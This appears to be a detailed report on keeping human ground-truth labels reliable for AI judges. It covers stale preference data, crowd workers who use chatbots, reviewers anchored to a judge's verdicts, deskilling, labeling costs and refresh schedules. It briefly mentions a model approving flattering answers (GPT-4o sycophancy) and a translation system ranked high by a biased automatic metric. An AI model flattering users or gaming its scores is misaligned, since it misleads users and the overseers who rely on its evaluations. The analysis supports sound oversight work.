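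The operator can also train the judge on new labels. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, left the judge model unchanged and trained only a short sequence of numbers placed before the rubric in its input. They tested four models on three qualities of a shopping chatbot's responses (bias, toxicity and personalization), and agreement with people improved in all 12 combinations. Giving the untrained models the longer guidelines written for human raters instead helped with toxicity but had mixed effects on the other two.

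The training used 9,615 rated responses, and people's standards did not change during the experiment, so the results don't show how many new labels a judge would need to switch from an old standard to a new one.

### When old labels help and when they mislead

A change in standards also affects the labels that the operator has already collected. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose giving older comparisons less weight when training the policy directly on people's choices. If T is the current time step and t is the step when someone gave a label, the label's weight is

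γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the invented service uses weekly steps and γ = 0.95. Last week's labels have a weight of 1, labels from 13 weeks earlier have 0.51, and the oldest labels in a year's collection have 0.07. The year's 52,000 labels together count as much as about 18,600 new ones. A sliding window is a cruder alternative that gives full weight to recent labels and none to the rest.

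Son and colleagues simulated a change in standards by switching the source of labels from one reward model to another at a certain step. The weighted method's advantage over standard training reached 20 percent when the change was recent and reversed most of the preferences. In another test, the labels shifted gradually from the opinions of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted the latest preferences more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for standard training. The two methods did equally well when preferences stayed the same.

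In one group of experiments, the researchers chose γ using the known date of the change, which a real operator would have to estimate. The choice of γ may not need to be precise, though, since values from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy in a simpler simulation.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wolf and colleagues, who found that pooling the labels from every round worked best. But in their experiments the same model supplied the labels in all four rounds, so a label from the first round was still correct in the fourth. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states that pooling assumes every label is a noisy sample of one stable preference. Collecting more labels then averages out the noise, but if the preference has changed, pooling averages the old preference with the new one.

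Suppose 70 percent of people used to prefer the longer of two answers, but only 40 percent do now. If the service pools 39,000 old comparisons with 13,000 new ones, the pooled share is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 = 62.5 percent. The reward model would still favor longer answers, and adding more old labels would move the pooled share further from the current 40 percent.

A small change may still be worth tolerating, because discarding old labels makes the estimate noisier. Take a topic with 300 old labels and 100 new ones, on which people are about evenly divided. The new labels alone have a standard error of 5 points. Pooling reduces this to 2.5 points, but also introduces an error equal to three-quarters of the change in preference, δ. Pooling is more accurate on average if

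2.5² + (0.75 × δ)² < 5²

which holds when δ is below about 5.8 points. With ten times as many labels of both ages, the limit falls to about 1.8 points. An operator with few new labels should therefore keep the old ones unless standards have moved a lot, while one with plenty of new labels can afford to discount the old ones sooner.

A single discount rate also reduces the weight of labels that are still correct. People may have changed their minds about length but not about accuracy. If the operator has people re-label some stored comparisons on each topic, it can discount old labels only on the topics where the answers have changed.

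## Whether the remaining human labels can serve as ground truth

Random audits, corrected averages and re-labeled anchors all use people's verdicts as ground truth. A verdict can be used to check the judge only if the person was able to evaluate the case and didn't rely on the judge's answer. Either condition can fail without leaving a sign in the data. For example, a label copied from a chatbot looks the same as one that someone spent ten minutes thinking about.

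### Labelers who ask a chatbot

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of how often crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46 percent of the 46 summaries, based on keystroke logs and a classifier trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries. They chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence of how often workers use a model when choosing between two responses.

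Suspected AI use also varies by platform. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They suspected that under 10 percent of participants on Prolific, which recruits people for research, gave AI-written answers, compared with over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers a model had written.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed the behavior more directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 tasks those workers submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers used ChatGPT for 1 percent of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time. Although 68 percent of the workers had done this at least once, 5 percent of them accounted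 for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could be lower for Prolific as a whole, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

About half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the forms most human labels take. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended answers. Workers were paid for 99.6 percent of their assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly forbidding AI.

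Many researchers rely on writing style to spot AI use, but a choice between response A and response B contains no writing to check. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, usually from their style or because the worker finished unusually fast.

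For the invented service, the average rate of chatbot use matters less than whether any one reviewer relies on a chatbot heavily. At 1 percent, about 10 of the week's 1,000 audit labels would come from a chatbot, which would hardly affect the results. But if ten reviewers label 100 responses each, and one of them copies every verdict from a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the judge, the audit would miss about a tenth of the judge's errors. The operator could notice this by comparing how often each reviewer agrees with the judge. If the judge is wrong on 5 percent of responses, an accurate, independent reviewer would agree with it on all 100 in only 0.6 percent of weeks.

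### Reviewers who see the judge's answer first

Operators sometimes show reviewers the AI's proposed label and ask them to confirm or correct it, so the human labels are no longer independent of the AI. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured the effect with 410 crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main experiment, five workers labeled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it.

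The workers who saw no suggestions chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed, while other workers who saw the proposals chose between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 proposals against each set of labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when GPT-4 misses themes or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

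The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the conversations. The independent workers found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while workers who had seen suggestions found it in 19. The assisted workers weren't any faster, but they were more confident that they understood the task.

Some systems use labels of this kind to decide which judges to trust. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a tool for evaluating AI applications in which reviewers build a reference set while looking at a first judge's labels. Reviewers have to select a label themselves instead of clicking "approve", which is meant to reduce automatic approval. This may not help much, because in two of the three formats that Schroeder and colleagues tested, workers also had to select every label themselves and still adopted most of the suggestions.

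Reviewers may agree with an AI more often because it pointed out real errors they had missed, so more agreement isn't always a bad sign. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) describe how their company reviews AI-generated video ads. On 60 ads, reviewers who saw an AI judge's findings marked the product as wrong in 58 percent of scenes. Two reviewers who worked without the findings marked 26 percent on average. One of those two had reviewed the same ads with the findings two weeks earlier. That reviewer marked 57 percent of scenes with the findings and 19 percent without them.

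The judge found nearly all the defective scenes in a separate set that people had labeled without seeing its output, but only 46 percent of its flags were right. Reviewers in the main study accepted 75 percent of its findings about products. They may have trusted it too much, but the ads in the main study also probably had more defects, which would make more of the flags correct. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the extra marks were right.

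Reviewers who don't see an AI judge's verdicts can disagree with many of them. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), two people checked whether evidence supported an AI agent's statements, without knowing the AI judges' verdicts. They agreed with all 60 sampled verdicts that a statement was supported. Of 60 verdicts that a statement was unsupported, one reviewer agreed with 32 and the other with 30.

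An operator who wants both an independent check and the judge's help can record the reviewer's verdict before they see the judge's finding and again afterward. The operator can use only the first verdict to measure the judge's accuracy, but the reviewer may correct an overlooked error in the second. Dietz also recommends that people decide before seeing any machine suggestion, and warns that errors compound when developers calibrate a judge on labels that people gave after seeing its answers.

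### What happens when reviewers copy half the verdicts

In the invented service's first week, people and the judge disagreed on 50 of 1,000 random responses. Suppose the operator now shows reviewers the judge's verdict. Half the time, regardless of the case, they adopt it without thinking, and otherwise they judge as carefully as before. About half of the disagreements then disappear.

| | Independent labels | Half copied from the judge |
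|---|---|---|
| Responses the judge seems to accept wrongly | 40 | 20 |
| Responses the judge seems to reject wrongly | 10 | 5 |
| Measured disagreement | 5% | 2.5% |
| Corrected estimate of the acceptance rate | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| R² between judge and labels | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Judge's actual errors a week | 50,000 | 50,000 |

If reviewers copy a share *a* of the verdicts at random, then

measured disagreement = (1 − a) × true disagreement

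If they copy more often on difficult cases, where the judge is also more likely to be wrong, the measured rate falls even further.

The usual statistics don't reveal the problem. The margin of error shrinks from 1.4 points to about 1, so the new estimate appears to rule out the correct figure of 85.4 percent. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the margin around the wrong number. The higher R² also suggests that 1,000 labels are now worth about 4,800 instead of 2,700, so the operator might decide that the audit can be smaller.

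The operator can measure the copying by hiding the judge's verdict on a random half of the audit. If reviewers disagree with the judge on 5 percent of responses when its verdict is hidden and 2.5 percent when it is shown, they may be copying half the time. With 500 responses in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the test needs several weeks of data. The test also can't distinguish copying from being persuaded by a good argument. To separate the two, the operator could show reviewers some verdicts that it knows to be wrong and count how many they approve.

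### Whether people lose the skill to judge

Even a fully independent label can be wrong if the reviewer isn't good enough at the task. People may get worse at a task when AI does most of it. Christiano, for example, worries that reviewers who are almost never consulted may forget what to do.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics then used it or not depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after.

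The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The drop in detection rates has several other possible explanations. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good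 period. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI in colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7 percent of examinations in the first phase and 30.0 percent in the last. Among experienced doctors the rate fell from 28.3 to 27.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

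Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention when they are used to AI help and recover once it is gone. If so, the problem is more habit than lost skill. The trials also counted different things, since adenomas need laboratory confirmation and the Norwegian doctors estimated polyp size by eye.

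The comparison best fits people who rate AI outputs when they have to find something small, such as one wrong figure in a long report. A reviewer who normally sees the judge's flags may search less carefully without them. The comparison fits less well when the task is to choose the kinder of two replies, because nothing is hidden. A reviewer in a blind random audit also practices the whole skill each time, unlike one who only confirms the judge's findings. In the study of video ads, a reviewer who had worked with the judge's findings marked 19 percent of scenes when reviewing without them, while a colleague who was new to the ads marked about a third. This difference is consistent with dependence on the judge, but the two reviewers may simply have different standards.

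### Fatigue and distress

The same reviewer also became less thorough over time. When the judge's findings were hidden, the share of scenes marked wrong fell from 25 percent in the first 20 ads to 21 percent in the next 20 and 12 percent in the last. The median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the reviewer had marked 61, 50 and 59 percent of scenes wrong in the same ads. This is one person's record, but it shows why the order of cases matters. If reviewers always label medical questions last, medical answers may look better than they are.

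Fatigue distorts an audit differently from copying. Suppose tired reviewers in the invented service wrongly accept half of the 150 bad responses in a week's sample, so they accept 925 responses instead of 850. They miss 20 of the judge's 40 wrong acceptances, but they also accept 55 bad responses that the judge correctly rejected. Their measured disagreement with the judge rises from 5 to 8.5 percent, which makes the judge look worse than it is. If the operator retrains the judge on these labels, it will learn to accept more bad responses.

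Repeating some early cases at the end of a session would show whether a reviewer has become less strict. Shorter sessions may help too, because careful comparison takes a long time. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers comparing pairs of answers. The researchers needed 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from models of very different ability and 10.4 minutes when both came from the same model.

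Some labels are also distressing to produce, because someone has to read the threats, abuse or instructions for self-harm that a model has written. How much of this each person sees depends on how cases are chosen. If 1 in 1,000 of the invented service's responses is disturbing, reviewers doing a random audit see about one a week. If the operator instead sends them the 1,000 responses that a safety filter flags, and a fifth of those are disturbing, they see 200. People who find this hard may skim, reject anything unpleasant on sight, or leave. The labels then come increasingly from people who can tolerate the material, who may not judge it as other users would.

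### The case against human labels

Feng and colleagues question whether human labels should serve as ground truth at all. They note that in two widely used datasets, people agreed on only 63 and 66 percent of comparisons. People also miss subtle errors in long answers and favor answers that confirm their false beliefs. The researchers therefore propose testing AI judges without human labels, by checking whether a judge's choices are consistent. A judge should make the same choice when the two answers swap places, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C.

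On complex tasks, people gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs when the order of the two items changed. The best models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

Ordinary crowd workers can be even less reliable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tested whether people and models can tell if "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reused labeling tasks from 14 research papers and found that language models' agreement with human coders closely tracked the coders' agreement with one another. Crowd workers' agreement with the coders was consistently lower.

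If a person is less accurate than the judge, counting every disagreement as the judge's mistake is unfair to the judge. Suppose a hurried reviewer reaches the verdict that careful deliberation would support 75 percent of the time, a prediction reaches it 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on

0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 32.5 percent

of cases. The prediction is right in about two-thirds of those, yet an audit would report an error rate of 32.5 percent instead of 15. An operator who overruled the prediction whenever the reviewer disagreed would make the service worse.

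Real reviewers may also approve a response because it is flattering or confident, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A model that predicts what people would say after checking the facts could in principle avoid this. On this view, a good enough prediction of a committee's considered verdict is more valuable than one tired person's actual verdict, and it doesn't require convening a committee.

### Facts and wants

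Part of this case is an argument for better human labels. If three reviewers are each right 75 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84 percent of the time. Giving the reviewers more time should help too. And to know that the prediction matches careful human judgments 85 percent of the time, someone must have compared the two.

Consistency can't replace comparison with human labels, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer is consistent whichever order the answers come in. Feng and colleagues support their consistency scores partly by showing that the scores correlate at about 0.8 with results on LLMBar, a benchmark that uses human labels.

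The stronger reply separates two kinds of question. Some are about facts, such as whether a dose is safe or a program works. People have no special authority over these, and developers can test a judge on them without asking what anyone prefers. In the colonoscopy study, a laboratory examined the tissue to identify adenomas rather than relying on the doctors' judgment, so the researchers could show that the doctors were missing some. Where a check like this exists and the judge does better on it than people do, the operator should stop using people's opinions as ground truth.

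Other questions are about what people want, such as whether a letter of condolence should be short or whether a chatbot should joke about its mistakes. No laboratory test can settle these, so a prediction that bereaved readers prefer short letters has to be checked against what those readers say or choose. A second model's agreement isn't enough, because models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. In the experiment on conversation themes, the labels from GPT-4 and Llama had an F1 score of 0.62 against each other, but 0.47 and 0.44 against the human majority.

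This also changes what disagreement between people means. If 60 percent of users prefer short letters and 40 percent prefer long ones, two random users will agree only 52 percent of the time, even if both know exactly what they want. The low agreement in the datasets that Feng and colleagues cite may therefore include real differences in taste. Asking the same person twice can help distinguish those differences from carelessness. It also matters whom the operator asks, because a crowd worker has no more authority than the judge over what a grieving family wants.

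Most labels mix questions of fact with questions of value. A reviewer may approve a program because they believe it passed its tests when it didn't. The label is wrong about the program, but it is still evidence that the reviewer wants programs that pass. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what evaluators believe about an AI system's behavior, so that developers can learn the right values from mistaken feedback. The proposal is preliminary, and their analysis also covers cases where the values remain ambiguous. A simpler method is to check the facts first, tell the reviewer the result, and ask only for their value judgment.

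If a model has a long record of correctly predicting what people want, its operator can reasonably place some trust in it and ask people for their judgments less often. But the operator can't stop asking altogether, because the record doesn't cover new kinds of response or later changes in people's standards.

Some questions that sound like matters of taste can also be tested as questions of fact. For example, a developer can find out which explanation is clearer by giving readers a short quiz to see which one taught them more. The quiz doesn't show whether the readers would have preferred a shorter explanation that taught them less.

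## What it costs to keep human labeling going

An operator who keeps collecting human judgments has to pay for the labels and for the work of finding suitable people, writing their instructions, training them and checking their work. The operator also has to wait for the labels, and may have to pay to keep the same people available for the next round.

### The price of one label

A label costs roughly the labeler's hourly pay multiplied by the time one judgment takes. Feng and colleagues timed researchers comparing two answers from the same model, as a refresh requires, and found that a comparison took 10.4 minutes. The table multiplies this time by hourly rates from two articles published in October 2026. The rates for engineers, physicists and attorneys are Bloomberg's figures, as repeated in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The copywriting rate comes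 from 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". The rate for a general rater is an assumption.

| Labeler | Hourly pay | One comparison | 52,000 comparisons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rater | $15 (assumed) | $2.60 | $135,000 |
| Copywriter | From $45 | $7.80 | $406,000 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | $20.80 | $1.08 million |
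| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $29.47 | $1.53 million |
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | $69.33 | $3.61 million |

These rates are what workers are paid. A developer that buys labels through a company such as Mercor, which recruits professionals and sells the data they produce, also has to cover that company's costs and profit.

Long answers cost much more to judge. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts grade six models' answers to 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and an expert needed about five hours to grade all six answers to a question. Two experts graded each answer, so the grading took more than 4,000 hours. In *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, Malone (2026) reports that platforms offer specialized professionals $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour,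 having one expert grade one answer would cost about $83.

Arnal and colleagues calculate that 150 questions, or about 1,500 hours of work, would have been enough to rank the six models reliably. They also tried an AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranked the models in the same order as the experts did but exaggerated the gaps between them. On a scale of 1 to 5, its average scores ran from 2.72 to 4.54, while the experts' ran from 3.04 to 4.14. A buyer who needed only the order could have used the AI judge, but would have had to pay the experts to find that out.

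AI judgments are much cheaper. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a family of AI evaluators for machine translation, the strongest of which finds errors about as well as experts do at roughly one-twentieth of the cost. If the same ratio held for the software engineer's comparison, an AI verdict would cost about $1. At that price, judging every response would cost the invented service $1 million a week, which it couldn't afford. Suppose it uses a simpler judge at 1 cent per verdict. The judge then costs $10,000 a week, while 1,000 comparisons by copywriters cost $7,800, so an operator that stopped collecting human labels to save money would be cutting the smaller expense.

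### From recruitment to retention

Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data, with deliveries over six weeks, costs about $500,000. Vendors don't have enough labelers to meet demand, so they favor customers with large budgets and well-known names. Buyers have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and a team that postpones a round may not get a later slot when it wants one. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

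Labels also go to waste if the buyer's training system can't use them before they become stale. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

Good instructions take work to write, and labelers can take longer to follow them. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to mark errors in English-to-Japanese translations and score each translation from 0 to 100. With clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a simpler scale, the average gap between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds, so at the same hourly pay each label would cost about 11 percent more.

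Changing the layout saved more time than the instructions added. When Zouhar and colleagues showed three translations of a passage side by side, the average time per translation fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, or 31 percent, and the translators agreed more closely. They saved part of that time by reading the original only once. A stronger translation on the same screen had a small but consistent effect on the others' scores. These times come from a second group of translators, who judged a different selection of systems. With one translation on the screen, they needed less than half as long as the first group, so one team's price per label doesn't reliably predict another's.

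Checking the labels adds to the cost. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had professional translators review error markings that they, a colleague or an automatic system had made. The study used only news articles, for budget reasons. If a review takes half as long as the original label, reviewing every label adds 50 percent to labor costs. An operator can spend less by reviewing a random sample, or only the labels that disagree with the judge.

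When a project ends, the people it trained find other work. Arnal and colleagues paid their experts a fixed monthly stipend. They warn that adding newer models becomes harder as the organization loses access to those experts. New experts would also have to grade some of the old answers so that their scores could be compared with the earlier ones.

### Rating answers and writing criteria

ChatGPT's fluency depended on thousands of workers who wrote example answers and rated the model's responses for companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI. 凤凰网 reports that people in the industry later worried that progress would stall, because chatbots trained on such ratings sounded intelligent but were often too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception, because models could learn from automatic tests. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics for other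 fields.

Demand for these professionals is strong. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each a day, or three hours' work at $45 an hour. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, and that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals affected by layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs elsewhere. Many would probably leave if they found steadier work.

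Some companies that grew by supplying labels in bulk are shrinking or closing. Sama, an annotation firm that once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is closing and selling its assets (Perrigo 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Scale AI cut about 14 percent of its workforce in 2025 and dozens more jobs in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, sees demand moving from large volumes of labels toward specialized evaluation. In July, Scale had hired a former Google Cloud executive as CEO, which Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interpreted as a turn toward business customers.

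These cases are weak evidence that AI laboratories want fewer general ratings. Sama blamed lawsuits, and several of Scale's customers paused their work after Meta, which competes with some of them, bought nearly half of the company. The December cuts fell on the team that does specialized work for AI laboratories, which is supposed to be the growing part of the market.

Projects for professionals can also end without warning. 凤凰网 describes a woman, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her content marketing job to AI and joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told the workers it was canceled. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes later. She accepted because she was afraid of losing this job too, and worked until she had to sleep. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*,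 a Communications Workers of America publication about US data workers in general, raises concerns about low wages, unpaid training, waiting for work and loss of access to work.

For the buyer, canceling a project saves money immediately, but it also breaks up a group of people who had learned the same standard.

### More spending, fewer fresh labels

Spending on human data is a poor measure of how many human labels a developer collects, as Katya's two projects show. In the canceled project, people wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. In the next one, they rated a chatbot's conversations with real users. Only the ratings were human labels, but spending on human data includes the wages for both projects.

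Suppose a developer has a budget of $1 million and spends 80 percent of it on comparisons at $5 each, which gets it 160,000 labels. The next year it doubles the budget but spends 80 percent on rubrics. The remaining $400,000 goes to comparisons that now require experts and cost $20 each, so it gets 20,000 fresh labels, seven-eighths fewer than the year before.

This could be sensible, but it leaves the developer with fewer labels for checking how the judge applies those rubrics. Leading laboratories don't disclose how they divide their spending, so we can't tell from Mercor's payments whether they're collecting more or fewer fresh labels.

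### How Meta renews its labels

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, September 2026) describes a program at Meta that keeps collecting labels on current conversations in which AI agents answer customers' questions on behalf of businesses. An AI judge decides whether each conversation succeeded and, if it didn't, whether the agent made a mistake or the business had never supplied the necessary information. The right answer depends on each business's prices, products and procedures, which can change.

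The program works as follows:

1. The judge and a human reviewer each label a sampled conversation, and the reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict.
2. If they agree, their verdict becomes the final label.
3. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer looks at both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides.
4. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.
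5. Meta adds the settled cases to reference sets that it uses to test its reviewers, partly through unannounced test items in their normal work. It tests new versions of the judge on a separate set that stays fixed.

When a reviewer and the judge disagree, Meta doesn't assume that either is right. It corrects the reviewer, rewrites the guidelines or improves the judge, depending on what went wrong.

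In the hypothetical service, people and the judge disagree on 50 of the week's 1,000 sampled responses. Settling those disagreements and auditing another 100 responses would take 150 extra judgments, or 15 percent more, while getting a second opinion on every response would take 1,000. The audit has to include responses on which the judge and the reviewer agreed, because nobody escalates a mistake that both of them make.

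Luo and Gao measure a judge's accuracy by its net detection rate, which is the share of real cases it detects minus the share of other cases it flags by mistake. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. The invented service's judge scores 0.72 at detecting good responses.

| Net detection rate | Agent's mistakes | Missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, first audit | −0.02 | 0.30 |
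| Judge, last reported audit | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human reviewers, last reported audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

At the first audit, the judge had been in use for over a year. It was no better than chance at detecting the agent's mistakes, although its individual parts had looked acceptable when measured. Human reviewers had been making up for its weakness.

The reviewers needed checking too. Tests every two weeks led Meta to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. After one investigation, a product's review process caught 81 percent of cases with missing information, up from 24 percent. People and the judge together did better than either alone at deciding whether an agent had completed its task. For one agent, together they were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the judge alone and 68 percent for people alone.

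Luo and Gao can't tell which part of the program caused the improvements, because Meta changed the guidelines, the judge, the reviewers' training and the audit sample during the same months. Over ten more weeks, most of the results stayed flat, and the judge lost about two-fifths of what it had gained on missing information. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the audit. Luo and Gao say this means the reviewers' accuracy could no longer be measured, not that it was perfect. One possible explanation is that the audit was no longer independent of the labels it was supposed to check.

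### A new human evaluation every year

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems each year on new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, which professional annotators evaluated in about 15 language pairs. The organizers collected recent texts, including news articles from February 2025, so that the texts were less likely to be in the systems' training data.

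Human scores changed the 2025 ranking of translation systems. The organizers had published an automatic ranking before the human scores were ready. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favor systems that write several translations and pick one by an automatic quality score. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. When people judged the translations, it did considerably worse than the top-rated systems, and Kocmi and colleagues concluded that the automatic scores were biased.

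The WMT organizers planned not to publish an automatic ranking in advance for the 2026 conference (WMT, 2026). In earlier years they could use automatic scores to drop weak systems before the human evaluation, but this time they planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones and, if there were too many entries, possibly some of the weakest. They also planned to show annotators several translations at once, which had saved time in experiments by Zouhar and colleagues.

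WMT is cutting back on other human work. Many language pairs in 2026 have no human reference translation, and translators can produce the rest by correcting a machine's draft. Fifteen partners, including Google, Microsoft, Tencent and several universities, sponsored the test translations and human evaluation.

WMT (2026) also uses the new labels to test automatic metrics. A separate task ranks metrics by how closely their scores correlate with that year's human scores, so metrics that worked well on older systems are tested again on newer ones.

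A yearly evaluation is too slow for many commercial services. Teams had to submit their translations by July 2 for a conference in November. That is fast enough to compare research systems, but a company that retrains its policy every month could replace the evaluated version several times before the conference.

### How often to refresh

An operator can estimate how often to refresh a judge by comparing the price of new labels with the harm from old ones. The schedule below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let C be the cost of one refresh, including enough labels for the precision the operator needs. Just after a refresh, staleness costs nothing. The weekly loss then grows by k dollars each week, so after T weeks it is k × T, and its average over the interval is half of that. Spreading the cost of the refresh over the same interval gives

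cost per week = C/T + (k × T)/2

A longer interval makes the refresh cheaper per week but increases the average loss. The total is lowest where the derivative is zero, which means that C/T² = k/2, so

T = √(2C/k)

With C = $20,000 and k = $400, the cheapest interval is √100, or 10 weeks.

| Weeks between refreshes | Refresh cost per week | Average loss per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
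| 5 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 40 | $500 | $8,000 | $8,500 |

The operator doesn't need a precise value of k. An estimate four times too high or too low changes the refresh interval by a factor of two, which adds only 25 percent to the total.

If a refresh costs four times as much, or $80,000, the cheapest interval doubles to 20 weeks and the total rises to $8,000 a week. Suppose the increase comes from recruiting and training new reviewers each time. Keeping the old team would bring the total back to $4,000 a week, so the operator could pay up to the $4,000 saved each week to keep them available.

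Any delay between sampling the responses and using the refreshed judge adds a separate cost. If the delay is six weeks, the weekly loss starts at 6 × $400 = $2,400 instead of zero, because the new labels are already six weeks old. The cheapest interval is still 10 weeks, but the total rises to $6,400 a week, so faster delivery could be worth paying for.

Real losses won't grow this steadily. They may jump when the operator retrains the policy or users start asking about new subjects, so a refresh soon after such a change may be worth more than a scheduled one.

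The operator also has to measure k. Suppose the judge's disagreement with people rises by 0.05 percentage points a week. On a million responses, the judge then gives 500 more wrong verdicts each week than the week before. If each one costs the service 80 cents, k is $400. To measure this rise, the operator has to compare the judge's verdicts with fresh human labels on random responses. It can do this at each refresh, before using the labels for retraining.

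The operator would have to average the results of several refreshes, because one comparison is too noisy. With 2,500 random labels at the start and end of a 10-week interval, the measured rise has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the true rise of 0.5 points.

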